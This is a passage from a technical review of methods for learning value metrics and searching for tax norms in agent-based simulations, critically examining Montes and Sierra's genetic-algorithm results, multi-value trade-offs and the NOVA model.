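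The comfort rule did not rank two routes when one had fewer changes and the other had shorter intervals, which happened in 28 per cent of cases. The researchers left the ranking in these cases to the network. The model with a single group put almost all of the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the looser rule let the network fit choices that had little to do with comfort. If so, the finding that travellers care most about comfort results partly from comfort having the loosest definition.

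Two further tests show that explaining choices can conflict with keeping the meaning of the values. A network with no named values matched 96.4 per cent of the choices, but its scores agreed with the definitions of the three values only about half the time or less. In another test, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues kept the named values but removed the part of the algorithm that gives their definitions priority. The single-group model then matched 89.5 per cent of the choices, up from 80.7. It improved because the metric labelled "time efficiency" had partly stopped measuring time, and agreed with its definition in only 64 per cent of comparisons.

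Two later studies used simulated agents, which lets researchers check the learned metrics against the true ones. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) gave the program graded comparisons of how much better one course of action is than another. They tested it on firefighters who balance professional practice against saving lives at any cost, and on drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. The learned metrics ranked pairs of action sequences correctly more than 98 per cent of the time for the firefighters and every time for the drivers.

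The program then had to infer from each agent's behaviour how much the agent cared about each value. For the firefighters it recovered the weights almost exactly. For the drivers it sometimes failed, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to much the same choices. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, and these weights still predicted 95 per cent of the driver's preferences between routes.

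An error like this could matter a great deal in a search over norms, because the data come from the society as it is and the search tries out rules that would change it. For example, a new fuel tax or a lower speed limit might break the link between saving time and saving fuel, and then the true and estimated weights would favour different policies.

The other study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), had the program learn about whole groups and ask the agents new questions as it learned. In a firefighter society of 15 agents, the result matched 96.8 per cent of preferences in the test data. In a society of 28 agents who drive cars and care about arriving, safety and comfort, it matched 90.8 per cent. The individual metrics were less reliable for the drivers. The comfort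 metric agreed with the true comparisons about 75 per cent of the time, so a model can predict overall preferences well while getting one of the values behind them wrong.

### How much the designer still decides

Learning how to measure values mostly shifts the designer's discretion to other choices. In all three studies, the researchers supplied the list of values and assumed that everyone in the society understood them in much the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of medicine, where there is near-agreement on what the main values mean. The assumption is harder to defend for equality in tax policy, where people may disagree about what equality means as much as about how important it is.

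The researchers also chose to combine the values by weighted addition and, in the train study, decided how many groups to report. The index they had adopted for this favoured two groups, but they settled on three because two explained the choices hardly any better than one.

Comparisons also leave part of the metric undetermined. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that graded comparisons determine the scores of the compared options only up to a constant, so adding 5 to every score would fit the answers equally well. The data can therefore show how much better one tax outcome is than another, but not which outcome is neutral. Plain comparisons, which record only the preferred option, determine even less. A designer who wants a score from −1 to +1 still has to choose the zero, and that choice matters when weighing the scores for several values against each other.

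A metric for equality also needs evidence of how people judge whole societies. People's choices about their own money would mostly show what they want for themselves, just as someone's choice between two trains is about their own journey. None of the three studies collected people's judgements about whole societies, though the method would allow it.

Learning does give researchers a way to find out that a metric is wrong, because they can check its predictions of people's judgements against answers the program has not seen. Montes and Sierra's equality score cannot be wrong within their model, because the model defines equality by the formula. Researchers could still test a handwritten metric against people's judgements, for example by showing people the two sets of five fortunes from the first step above, without the Gini figures, and asking which society is more equal. If most people chose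 the one where the poorest has 26.8, the designer would have a reason to doubt that the Gini index measures what those people mean by equality.

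## Estimating alignment and searching for the best setting

Alignment is an average over every path the society might take, and there are too many paths to list. In the tax society, each agent's starting wealth is random, and so is whether the authority catches each evader at each step. Even with the starting wealth fixed, ten evaders and ten steps allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of detection. The designer therefore estimates each setting's alignment from a sample of paths and searches by comparing the estimates.

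### Averaging over random runs

Monte Carlo estimation means estimating an average from random samples. Montes and Sierra sample 500 ten-step paths for every normative system they test.

The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true average. It equals the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. Scores between −1 and +1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, which happens when half the runs score −1 and half score +1. So

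standard error ≤ 1/√500 ≈ 0.045

Halving this error takes four times as many runs.

The limit on the standard error is tighter near the top of the scale, because scores that average 0.93 cannot include many at −1. Scores with an average of m have a standard deviation of at most √(1 − m²), so the standard error for an average of 0.93 is at most 0.016.

Montes and Sierra also scored a society where the exact answers are known, one with no taxes, detection or fines, so everyone keeps their starting wealth. Each evader has a one in five chance of being in the poorest fifth, so the true fairness alignment is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. Montes and Sierra estimated −0.59, and an error of 0.01 is expected because the standard error is about 0.011. For equality, the exact answer and the estimate are both about 0.34. Five hundred runs are enough to tell a good tax code from a bad one, but not to reliably rank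 two codes whose alignments differ by less than about 0.01.

### Searching without a gradient

Many optimisation programs rely on a gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each parameter rose slightly. The program takes a small step in the direction that raises the score fastest, then recalculates the gradient. Montes and Sierra do not use one because deriving it would require a formula for alignment in terms of the twelve parameters, which they consider needlessly demanding. They also say alignment is not differentiable, meaning it has no well-defined slope, because it is estimated from a sample of simulated runs.

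In a single run, a tiny rise in a tax rate usually leaves every evader in the same wealth group, so the fairness score doesn't change. Occasionally it pushes one evader across a boundary, and the score jumps by 0.2. But averaging over all possible runs can smooth out the jumps. If the detection probability is p, a pattern with k catches in 100 attempts has probability pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ. The true alignment is a weighted sum of such terms, so it has a slope at every value of p, although computing it is difficult.

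That difficulty has shrunk. In *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) adapted a technique in which a program computes slopes, or gradients, alongside its ordinary results, so that it could handle the discrete choices and random events of agent-based models. They applied it to three well-known simulations, which covered the formation of firms, an epidemic, and Sugarscape, in which agents compete for food on a grid. Fitting the models to data took less computation with the gradients, although the estimates can fail when a model strays far from what its average behaviour would predict. They did not tune norms, but a designer could use the same kind of gradient to do so, and would have to rewrite the simulation first.

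### The genetic algorithm

Montes and Sierra use a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the best. Each candidate here is a normative system with all twelve numbers filled in, and the algorithm needs only a score for each one.

1. The program creates 100 candidates at random within the allowed ranges and estimates the alignment of each from 500 paths.
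2. It picks parents by tournament. It draws two candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher score, then repeats this to find the other parent.
3. It produces children by intermediate recombination, which blends the parents' numbers, and adjusts them so that the shares of the fund still add up to 1.
4. When there are enough children, they replace the old population, except that the five best old candidates, called elites, take the places of the five worst children.
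5. It repeats the cycle until a candidate scores above 0.9, until 50 generations pass without a new best candidate, or until it reaches 500 generations.

In the usual form of intermediate recombination, each number in a child is

a × (first parent's number) + (1 − a) × (second parent's number)

where a is a random number between −p and 1 + p. Montes and Sierra set p to 0.25, so parents with fines of 40 and 60 per cent can have a child with any fine from 35 to 65 per cent. Many genetic algorithms also make random changes to the children, called mutations. Montes and Sierra leave these out because blending can already reach beyond the parents. The reach depends on how different the parents are, however. Fines of 50 and 51 per cent produce only fines between 49.75 and 51.25 per cent. Once the population has gathered around one kind of tax code, the program has no way to jump to a very different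 one.

Tournaments use only the order of the scores, so they work even when some alignments are negative. *Optimizing carbon tax for decentralized electricity markets using an agent-based model* (2020), an earlier application of genetic algorithms to policy, instead makes a candidate's chance of breeding proportional to its score. This was possible with that paper's measure of reward, but with alignments the designer would first have to shift the scale to avoid negative probabilities.

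A full-length search runs for 500 generations with a population of 100 and uses 500 paths per candidate. That makes 25 million paths, or 250 million steps of the society, which would take about seven hours at a thousand paths per second. The search would test at most 50,000 normative systems, compared with 10.6 billion on even a coarse grid. Montes and Sierra expect the amount of computation to grow with the size of the society but leave open how fast.

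### What the search found

| | Best setting for equality | Best setting for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest group to richest | 20%, 29%, 26%, 35%, 27% | 1%, 30%, 37%, 72%, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest group to richest | 20%, 22%, 19%, 26%, 13% | 2%, 23%, 42%, 24%, 9% |
| Probability of detection | 44% | 45% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Alignment with no taxes or enforcement | 0.34 | −0.59 |

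An equality score of 0.95 means an average Gini index of about 0.025, so the agents end up with nearly equal wealth. A fairness score of 0.93 means that on average 9.65 of the ten evaders finish in the poorest fifth.

Montes and Sierra explain the equality setting as a compromise. The tax rates are similar across groups, so richer agents pay more in absolute terms, and the payouts are fairly even. Much lower rates would move too little money to close the gaps, and they argue that much higher rates could make rich and poor swap places.

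Under the fairness setting, by contrast, the authority takes 72 and 66 per cent from the top two groups and gives the largest share of the fund to the middle group. Almost no money enters or leaves the poorest group. In the society of five compliant agents with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, one step under these rules leaves them with 12.8, 54.2, 92.1, 54.2 and 43.6. The middle agent becomes the richest, while the poorest gains less than 3.

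Detection and fines are about the same here as in the equality setting, so Montes and Sierra conclude that the rules punish evaders mainly by taking money from the upper groups, where undetected evaders end up, and sending it to the middle, where most agents are honest. Evaders who are already poor then cannot recover.

The part about the poorest group is convincing, but the part about the upper groups leaves out the fine for evasion. A tax rate of 66 per cent costs a rich evader nothing until the authority catches it. Suppose the agent with 90 is an evader and the authority catches it. The tax is already so high that a moderate fine brings the total above the agent's entire wealth, whether the fine is a fraction of the tax or of that wealth, so the agent loses everything. After the payout it has 15.9, close to the poorest agent's 13.4. If it had owed only the evaded tax, it would have ended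 with 43.6. With a 45 per cent chance of detection at each step, the authority catches 99.7 per cent of evaders at least once in ten steps.

### What "optimal" means here

The program stops searching once a setting scores above 0.9, and both of these settings do. Montes and Sierra call them optimal, but they are good settings that the search reached early, and the program did not look for better ones.

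The stopping level also makes the length of the scale matter, which it otherwise would not. If the designer halved every equality score, no code could score above 0.5, so the program would never reach 0.9. It would search for longer and might return different tax rates.

A calculation shows how different two successful tax codes can be. If every tax rate is 100 per cent, each group gets a fifth of the fund and detection is at its maximum of 1/2, every honest agent holds one payout after each step. An evader holds one payout plus another for each step since the authority last caught it. After several steps, about half of the evaders hold one payout, a quarter hold two and an eighth hold three, for an average of two.

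Leave out the growth of the fund for a moment and count wealth in payouts. The 190 honest agents hold 190 and the ten evaders hold about 20, which makes 210. The gaps between honest agents and evaders add up to 190 × 10 = 1,900, and those among the evaders to about 60. The Gini index is therefore

G ≈ 1,960 / (200 × 210) ≈ 0.047

and the equality score is about 0.907. With the 5 per cent growth, the old payouts that evaders have kept are smaller than the new ones, so their lead shrinks and the score rises to between 0.91 and 0.92.

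This code confiscates everyone's wealth at every step, and it would have stopped the search just as the published code did. The published code scores higher, at 0.95, but the program never compared the two. If the search had found a confiscatory code first, that code could have become the recommendation.

The exact percentages therefore mean little. Equality does not explain why the fourth group should pay 35 per cent and the richest 27, or why the second group should pay more than the third. Montes and Sierra's 2022 paper does not independently support these numbers. It repeats all twelve parameters of both settings from the 2021 paper to the percentage point, and two separate random searches would almost never produce identical values.

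Running the search from several random starts, with no stopping level, would give a designer much more information. If all the searches ended near the same rates, those rates would deserve some attention. If they ended far apart with nearly equal scores, the designer could choose among the results on other grounds, such as which set of rates takes the least from people.

### Why the best score is too high

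Random error causes a different problem, because a candidate can come first partly by luck in its 500 runs. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average even if each option's estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the online encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85.

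The overstatement depends on how much the candidates really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that, for independent errors, comes to

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard error of each estimate, s is the spread of the candidates' true scores, and K is the number of candidates. The factor κ is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.85 for three candidates and about 2.5 for 100.

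Suppose e is 0.01 in the tax society. Early in the search, when the candidates are very different and the true spread is 0.1, the best score in a generation is too high by only about 0.0025. Later, when the candidates are more alike and the spread is 0.01, it is too high by about 0.018. Lucky selection may therefore have slightly inflated the published alignments of 0.95 and 0.93, but the early stop is a much bigger concern here.

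The problem becomes serious when each simulation takes so much computation that the designer can run only a few. Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a fixed set of test questions. The final scores exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

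Montes and Sierra say that keeping the five best candidates guarantees that the best alignment never falls from one generation to the next. This holds for the estimated alignment if the program stores each estimate instead of recomputing it. The true alignment can still fall, because a new candidate whose estimate is high by chance can displace a better one and then be kept among the five.

The simplest remedy is to rerun the winning setting with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's random draws. Ten thousand new paths would reduce the standard error to 0.01 or less and add 0.04 per cent to the computation of a full-length search. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

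Rerunning the chosen setting with fresh seeds corrects its reported score but need not change which setting is chosen. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between estimating how good the chosen option is and choosing the best one. Someone who cares only about the choice can sensibly pick the option with the highest estimate, even though that estimate is inflated.

Sharing random numbers across candidates can improve the choice of tax code. The designer gives every candidate the same 500 sets of starting fortunes and the same draws for detection, so that no code wins because it happened to start with a more equal society. If the scores of two codes have the same variance and a correlation of 0.9 across runs, sharing cuts the variance of their difference by 90 per cent, which makes the comparison as precise as one with ten times as many independent runs. A long search may adapt the tax code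 to those 500 starts, much as Hu and Tang's language models adapted to a reused set of questions, so the final score should come from new draws.

None of these remedies can correct a mistake in the simulation. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could raise expected employment above that of random assignment. A standard method, which learns a model from past data and uses it to evaluate new policies, still produced estimated gains of around 60 per cent. Using separate data to choose a policy and to evaluate it does not reliably prevent this, because optimisation tends to select decisions whose value the model overestimates.

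A norm search can exploit errors in the same way. The agents in the tax society behave the same even when the authority takes everything they own, so the confiscatory code would score above 0.9 no matter how many fresh seeds were run. If real people would hide their wealth or leave, only a better behaviour model could reveal the mistake.

### Other ways to search

Riad and colleagues use a variant of the genetic algorithm to handle several values at once. Montes and Sierra name simulated annealing as an alternative to the genetic algorithm. Simulated annealing keeps a single candidate and tries small random changes to it. It accepts every improvement and also accepts some changes for the worse, with probability e^(−loss/temperature). It accepts a loss of 0.05 about 61 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but less than 1 per cent of the time at 0.01. The program starts at a high temperature,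 which lets it leave a mediocre region, and gradually lowers it.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws each batch of candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the best ones. This lets it account for interactions between parameters. If a high fine makes up for a low chance of detection, for example, the distribution stretches along the combinations of the two that score well. The method suits continuous parameters such as tax rates, but the designer must add a way to keep parameters within their bounds and make the shares add up to 1.

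Both methods still need many simulations. Some of these can be replaced by a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts a candidate's score from its parameters. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, added surrogates to a genetic algorithm and to particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move through the search space towards the best points found so far. In each round they used the surrogate to rank all the candidates, ran the real simulation on only the top half, and retrained the surrogate on the results. Without such checks, a search can settle on a setting that looks good only because the surrogate mispredicts its score.

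Habtemariam and Lee were calibrating models, which means looking for parameters that make a simulation match data, but the search problem is much the same. They tried 48 combinations of optimiser, surrogate and measure of fit on two economic simulations. Compared with the best search without a surrogate, the best combinations cut the error in the recovered parameters by 20 per cent on one simulation and 64 per cent on the other, and computing time by 32 and 61 per cent. The time savings were mostly reliable but the accuracy gains were not, and Habtemariam and Lee acknowledge that these figures describe the best combinations found rather than a typical benefit. The best combination also differed between the two simulations, so a designer can't simply reuse one that worked on another model.

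Bayesian optimisation uses the surrogate to choose every new test. As *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) explains, the surrogate gives a predicted score and a measure of its uncertainty for each untested setting. A common rule is to test the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 0.80. One untested setting has a predicted score of 0.81 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and another has a predicted score of 0.75 with an uncertainty of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 0.011 for the first setting and 0.038 for the second. The program tests the second setting because, despite its lower predicted score, it has a better chance of scoring well above 0.80.

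In *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, Munson, Dey and Mak (2026) applied this method to a version of Sugarscape in which harvesting and eating sugar causes pollution. They tuned separate taxes on trading and consuming sugar, and a pollution limit above which agents may not harvest. Each search ran 105 settings 150 times, for a total of 15,750 runs, compared with up to 25 million for the genetic algorithm. In a shorter comparison with 50 rounds, Bayesian optimisation reached a Gini index of about 0.170, and random search reached about 0.205.

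The saving may be smaller for the tax society, which has eleven free parameters. Munson and colleagues tuned three, and they note that the method works quickly when there are few. Their program also returns the setting with the best observed score, so that setting still needs a fresh test.

A more efficient search does not improve a poor value metric. In a simulation by Munson and colleagues, the policy with the lowest Gini index set the strictest pollution limit the search allowed, and only 1 per cent of the 200 agents were alive at the end. They calculated the index from the survivors alone, so the deaths did not count against the policy.

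## Serving several values at once

Tuning a tax code for equality gives a different result from tuning it for fairness, and a society can have only one tax code at a time. To measure the trade-off, Montes and Sierra scored both codes on both values. The code tuned for equality scores −0.28 on fairness, and the code tuned for fairness scores 0.60 on equality.

### What each value costs the other

The best fairness score from any search is 0.93, but the equality setting scores −0.28 on fairness, so a government that adopts it loses 1.21 points of fairness. The best equality score is 0.95, and the fairness setting scores 0.60 on equality, so a government that adopts it loses only 0.35 points of equality.

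Fairness suffers more because ten evaders among 200 agents barely affect the Gini index, wherever they end up in the distribution. Under the resulting setting, evading tax is cheaper than paying it. The authority catches an evader 44 per cent of the time and, if the fine is a fraction of the tax, charges 1.61 times the tax, so the evader pays on average 0.44 × 1.61 = 0.71 of what it owes.

Montes and Sierra's wording leaves the meaning of the fine open, but the fairness score also supports that reading. If the fine instead took 61 per cent of an evader's wealth, any evader caught at the last step would lose at least 81 per cent of its wealth and finish in the poorest fifth. That would happen to 44 per cent of evaders, so the fairness score could not fall below 2 × 0.44 − 1 = −0.12. The reported score, −0.28, is lower.

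The fairness setting, by contrast, narrows wealth gaps as a side effect of taxing the top groups heavily. Montes and Sierra note that it also impoverishes many honest agents, most of whom end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

The two losses look less lopsided when both settings are compared with a society that has no taxes or enforcement, which scores 0.34 on equality and −0.59 on fairness. The equality setting still raises fairness by 0.31, which is 20 per cent of the largest fairness gain the searches found. The fairness setting raises equality by 0.26, which is 43 per cent of the largest equality gain.

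The two metrics don't have to conflict. If every honest agent had 100 and the ten evaders had 30 each, fairness would be +1 and equality 0.93. But the rules can hardly produce such a society, because only the fines target evaders, and the fines are too weak to make evasion cost more on average than paying.

The fairness setting therefore keeps the whole poorest group poor, including at least 30 honest agents. If all 40 members had 30 and everyone else had 100, fairness would still be +1, but equality would drop to 0.74. Rules that could withhold payouts from caught evaders might avoid keeping honest agents poor, so part of the conflict between the values comes from the designer's choice of norms.

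### Multiplying the scores

A search needs a single number to maximise. Montes and Sierra first get one by multiplying the equality and fairness scores of each final state, then averaging the products over the runs. If both scores are negative, they make the product negative too, because it would otherwise be positive and count as a good result.

Multiplying the scores for two values favours balanced results. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.25, although both pairs add up to 1. The search reached a product of 0.66, with 0.71 on equality and 0.88 on fairness. This product is not comparable with the 0.95 or 0.93 of the single-value searches, because the product of two scores between 0 and 1 is smaller than either score.

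The 0.66 may also be slightly too high. Multiplying the two averages gives only 0.71 × 0.88 = 0.62. The average product could be higher because the two scores rise and fall together across runs, but the two figures agree to within about 0.01 for the three other settings that Montes and Sierra scored. Only the setting that the search picked for its high product shows a clear gap, as would happen if its score was high partly by luck.

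A more basic flaw in the formula is that raising a positive value lowers the combined score when the other value is negative. For example, if equality is at −0.2 and fairness at 0.5, their product is −0.1. If fairness improves to 1 and equality stays the same, the product falls to −0.2.

This happens in the published results. Compared with no rules, the equality setting raises equality from 0.34 to 0.95 and fairness from −0.59 to −0.28. Yet the combined score falls from −0.22 to −0.26, so the formula ranks the equality setting below no rules even though it improves both values.

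The flaw probably did not decide the final result, since the winning setting scores above zero on both values, where improving either one raises the product. It could still misdirect the search early on, when many random candidates score below zero on fairness and the formula penalises those that do well on equality. The designer can fix this by first converting each score to a scale from 0 to 1, adding 1 and halving, so that the product never falls when one value improves and the other holds steady. On that scale, multiplying the average scores gives 0.35 for the equality setting and 0.14 for no rules.

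### Raising the worst score

Montes and Sierra also propose a measure that they call compatibility. A set of values is compatible to degree d under a normative system if the system's alignment with every value in the set is at least d. The highest such d is simply the lowest of the alignments:

compatibility = min over v in V of Algn(N, v)

The equality setting has a compatibility of −0.28, the fairness setting 0.60 and the product setting 0.71. A further search that maximised compatibility directly reached 0.74.

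| | Highest product | Highest compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest group to richest | 2%, 79%, 56%, 65%, 59% | 4%, 60%, 74%, 33%, 58% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest group to richest | 2%, 28%, 25%, 35%, 10% | 3%, 37%, 35%, 16%, 9% |
| Probability of detection | 31% | 45% |
| Fine | 77% | 85% |
| Equality | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Fairness | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Average product | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Both settings almost completely cut off the poorest group, as the fairness setting does. Under the second, the society splits into two clusters, one above a wealth of 50 and one below, with all the evaders in the lower one. Montes and Sierra concede that the second setting is not much of an improvement. It scores 0.03 higher on equality but 0.14 lower on fairness.

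The search ended with equal scores on both values, as one should expect, although the researchers remark that nothing required it to. As long as one value is ahead and the rules allow a trade, the search can raise the minimum by giving up some of that value for the other.

The balance also depends on where the designer set the zero of each scale. The second setting achieves 88 per cent of the largest possible fairness gain over having no rules, but 66 per cent of the largest possible equality gain. A search that maximised the smaller of these percentages would have moved further towards equality. Scoring 0.74 on both values is a compromise between two formulas, and does not show that the values are equally well served.

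The order of the calculation also matters. Compatibility is the minimum of two averages, but a designer could instead average the lower score from each run. For example, one tax code might score 1 on equality and 0 on fairness in half the runs, and the reverse in the other half, while another scores 0.4 on both in every run. The first code has the higher compatibility, 0.5 against 0.4, but under the alternative its score falls to 0 while the second code's stays at 0.4.

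| | Average equality | Average fairness | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First code | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second code | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first code scores higher on compatibility, although it fails one value completely in every run. A real society runs only once, so a designer who wants both values served in the same society should take the lower of the two values' scores in each run and average those.

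The published settings show that high compatibility guarantees little here. Suppose the government made a single random draw, with an 88 per cent chance of adopting the product setting and a 12 per cent chance of adopting the equality setting. The expected scores would be about 0.74 on both equality and fairness, the same as under the setting with the highest compatibility. But there would be a 12 per cent chance of people living under the equality setting, which lets most evaders prosper.

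### Keeping the whole front

Both methods fix how the values trade off against each other before the search starts. A designer can instead search for all the reasonable compromises and choose among them afterwards. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of settings that no other setting dominates. None of the four tax codes that Montes and Sierra found dominates another, and each dominates having no rules.

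A common way to trace the Pareto front is to optimize a weighted sum of the scores and vary the weights. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) does this for a decision-maker's losses and fairness, varying the weight on fairness from 0 to 1 and keeping the best policy at each weight. Stakeholders can then see how much loss they must accept for a given level of fairness.

In the tax society, the same exercise on the four published codes gives the following winners:

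| Weight on equality | Code with the highest weighted score |
|---|---|
| Below 31% | Fairness setting |
| 31% to 82.4% | Product setting |
| 82.4% to 82.9% | Highest-compatibility setting |
| Above 82.9% | Equality setting |

The setting with the highest compatibility wins only within a range of weights half a percentage point wide, and even that may be due to rounding. Weighted sums in general can miss a compromise that no other option dominates. If two extreme codes score (1, 0) and (0, 1), a code that scores 0.45 on both values never wins, because one of the extremes scores at least 0.5 at any weight.

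Munson and colleagues optimised environmental policies separately for survival, welfare and equality in the Sugarscape model of pollution and trade, and found trade-offs between the three. The best policy for survival kept only 13 per cent of the agents alive, with a Gini index of 0.39 and a welfare score of 49. The best policy for welfare raised that score to 93 but cut survival to 8 per cent. The best policy for equality lowered the Gini index to 0.16 but left only 1 per cent of the agents alive. Three separate optima give little information about the policies in between, and Munson and colleagues suggest multi-objective Bayesian optimisation as the next step.

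*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds such compromises. Its programs learn climate policies in a simulation called JUSTICE, and ten runs from different random seeds yield a Pareto set that trades economic output against global temperature. The policy it selects as the "climate policy" leads to slightly more warming than the coolest option but offers a much larger economic gain, which a designer could discover only by seeing the neighbouring options. A compromise from the set also does slightly better than the single solution of another model, RICE50+, on both output and temperature.

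### NOVA and its searches

Riad and colleagues brought this approach to the tax society with a model called NOVA, the Norms Optimisation and Value Alignment Model. They ran it once with equality and fairness, and once with five values that belong to different parties:

| Party | Value | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Equality | The Gini index, as before |
| Group 3 | Fairness | Evaders in the poorest fifth, as before |
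| Group 5, the richest | Wealth | The group's share of all wealth |
| Group 4 | Gained amount | The group's gain as a fraction of the money collected |
| Group 1, the poorest | Collect portion | 1 minus the group's own tax rate |

Riad and colleagues gave Group 2 no value so that they could see how the other groups' values affect it. The last three entries are interests of particular groups, not values in Schwartz's sense, which hold across situations. The score for the poorest group rises as a tax rate falls and does not measure how the group fares.

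Treating a group's interest as a value can create severe conflicts. In an earlier version of the paper by Riad and colleagues, the solution that is best for the richest group leaves it with 99.9 per cent of all wealth. Equality then scores −0.60, the formula's result when a fifth of the population owns everything in equal shares.

The searches use evolutionary algorithms that keep a varied population rather than a single best candidate. NSGA-II, one of the four that Riad and colleagues tried, sorts the candidates into layers. The first layer contains those that no other candidate dominates, the second contains those that only first-layer candidates dominate, and so on. Within a layer, it ranks candidates with few close neighbours higher, which spreads the population along the front. SPEA2 and MOMBI2 rank candidates in other ways, and MOEA/DD splits the problem into many smaller ones, each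 covering a different part of the front.

Each algorithm ran 30 times on each problem. Riad and colleagues compared whole fronts by hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more than two values) between a front and a fixed point that represents the worst outcome. If the worst point is (0, 0) and a front contains (0.6, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.4), the area is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66. Adding a compromise at (0.7, 0.8) increases the area to 0.70, while adding a dominated setting doesn't change it.

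| Average hypervolume | Two values | Five values |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II | 0.904 | 0.322 |
| SPEA2 | 0.863 | 0.343 |
| MOEA/DD | 0.860 | 0.386 |
| MOMBI2 | 0.031 | 0.378 |

With two values, NSGA-II has the highest average, but its lead over SPEA2 and MOEA/DD is not statistically reliable. With five values, NSGA-II comes last. MOEA/DD and MOMBI2 are statistically tied for first, and MOEA/DD does best on a second measure, the distance to the best front in all the algorithms' combined results.

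Five values are harder partly because dominance becomes rare. If scores on different values were independent, the chance that one of two random settings dominates the other would be 1 in 2 with two values, but only 1 in 16 with five. An algorithm that ranks mainly by dominance then has little basis for ranking settings, and people have a much longer list of options to choose from.

Hypervolume compares algorithms only by the scores the program gives them, and there is reason to doubt NOVA's scores. The earlier version of the paper lists fairness scores of up to 7, although the metric cannot exceed 1. The two versions' hypervolume figures match to six decimal places, so both apparently report the same searches. Those searches seem to have used a formula other than the printed one.

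### Does NOVA beat the earlier settings?

Riad and colleagues conclude that NOVA achieves better results than Montes and Sierra did, although it serves two values at once. They compare two NOVA solutions with the two single-value settings from 2021.

| | Fairness | Equality | Detection | Sum of the fund shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality setting (2021) | 0 as printed, −0.28 in the original | 0.95 | 44% | 100% |
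| Fairness setting (2021) | 0.93 | 0.59 | 45% | 100% |
| First NOVA solution | 0.80 | 0.86 | 92% | 276% |
| Second NOVA solution | 0 | 0.93 | 99.9% | 269% |

Even at face value, the scores do not fully support the claim. The second NOVA solution has the same fairness as the equality setting printed by Riad and colleagues, but less equality. This solution looks competitive only if one restores the original −0.28. The first solution is a good compromise, but each of the 2021 settings still outperforms it on the value that setting was tuned for.

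The comparison leaves out the compromises that Montes and Sierra published in 2022, which would be a more suitable baseline. The first NOVA solution scores higher on both values than the setting with the highest compatibility. It scores higher than the product setting on equality but lower on fairness.

The larger problem is that both NOVA solutions break the model's limits on detection (at most 1/2) and on the fund shares (a sum of 1). If applied literally, the first solution would pay out 2.76 times the fund at every step. Perhaps the program divides the shares by their sum before using them, which would give five nearly equal shares and cause no problem.

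The detection rate is harder to excuse, because it appears to explain the high fairness score. Under the first NOVA solution, an evader in the poorest group who is caught owes a tax of 78 per cent of its wealth and a fine of nearly half that amount. Together these exceed its wealth, so it loses everything. The next payout lifts it to roughly 60 per cent of an honest agent's wealth. If the authority fails to catch it one step later, a second payout puts it ahead of the honest agents. The share of evaders in the poorest fifth at the end is therefore close to the chance of detection at the last step. A detection rate of 92 per cent gives a fairness score of about 0.83, near the printed 0.80. At the permitted maximum of 50 per cent, the same taxes and fine would give a score of about 0.

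The printed rates may be raw search variables, which the program halves to respect the cap. The first solution would then have a detection rate of 46 per cent, but by the same calculation its fairness score would be slightly negative, so the printed score would be wrong instead.

NOVA shows that evolutionary algorithms can return many compromises from one search and that the best algorithm depends on the number of values, but not that better compromises exist within the original rules. Testing that would require rerunning the search with the cap and the shares enforced, scoring the results with the original formulas on new random runs, and comparing them with the 2022 settings.

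### What the agents vote on

A Pareto front offers several solutions, so Riad and colleagues have the simulated citizens vote for one. Each of the 200 agents picks one norm parameter at random as its favourite, gives it most of the weight, for example 0.8, and splits the rest among the others. It then votes for the solution with the highest weighted sum of parameters, and the solution with the most votes wins. For tax rates and fund shares, an agent uses the figure for its own wealth group.

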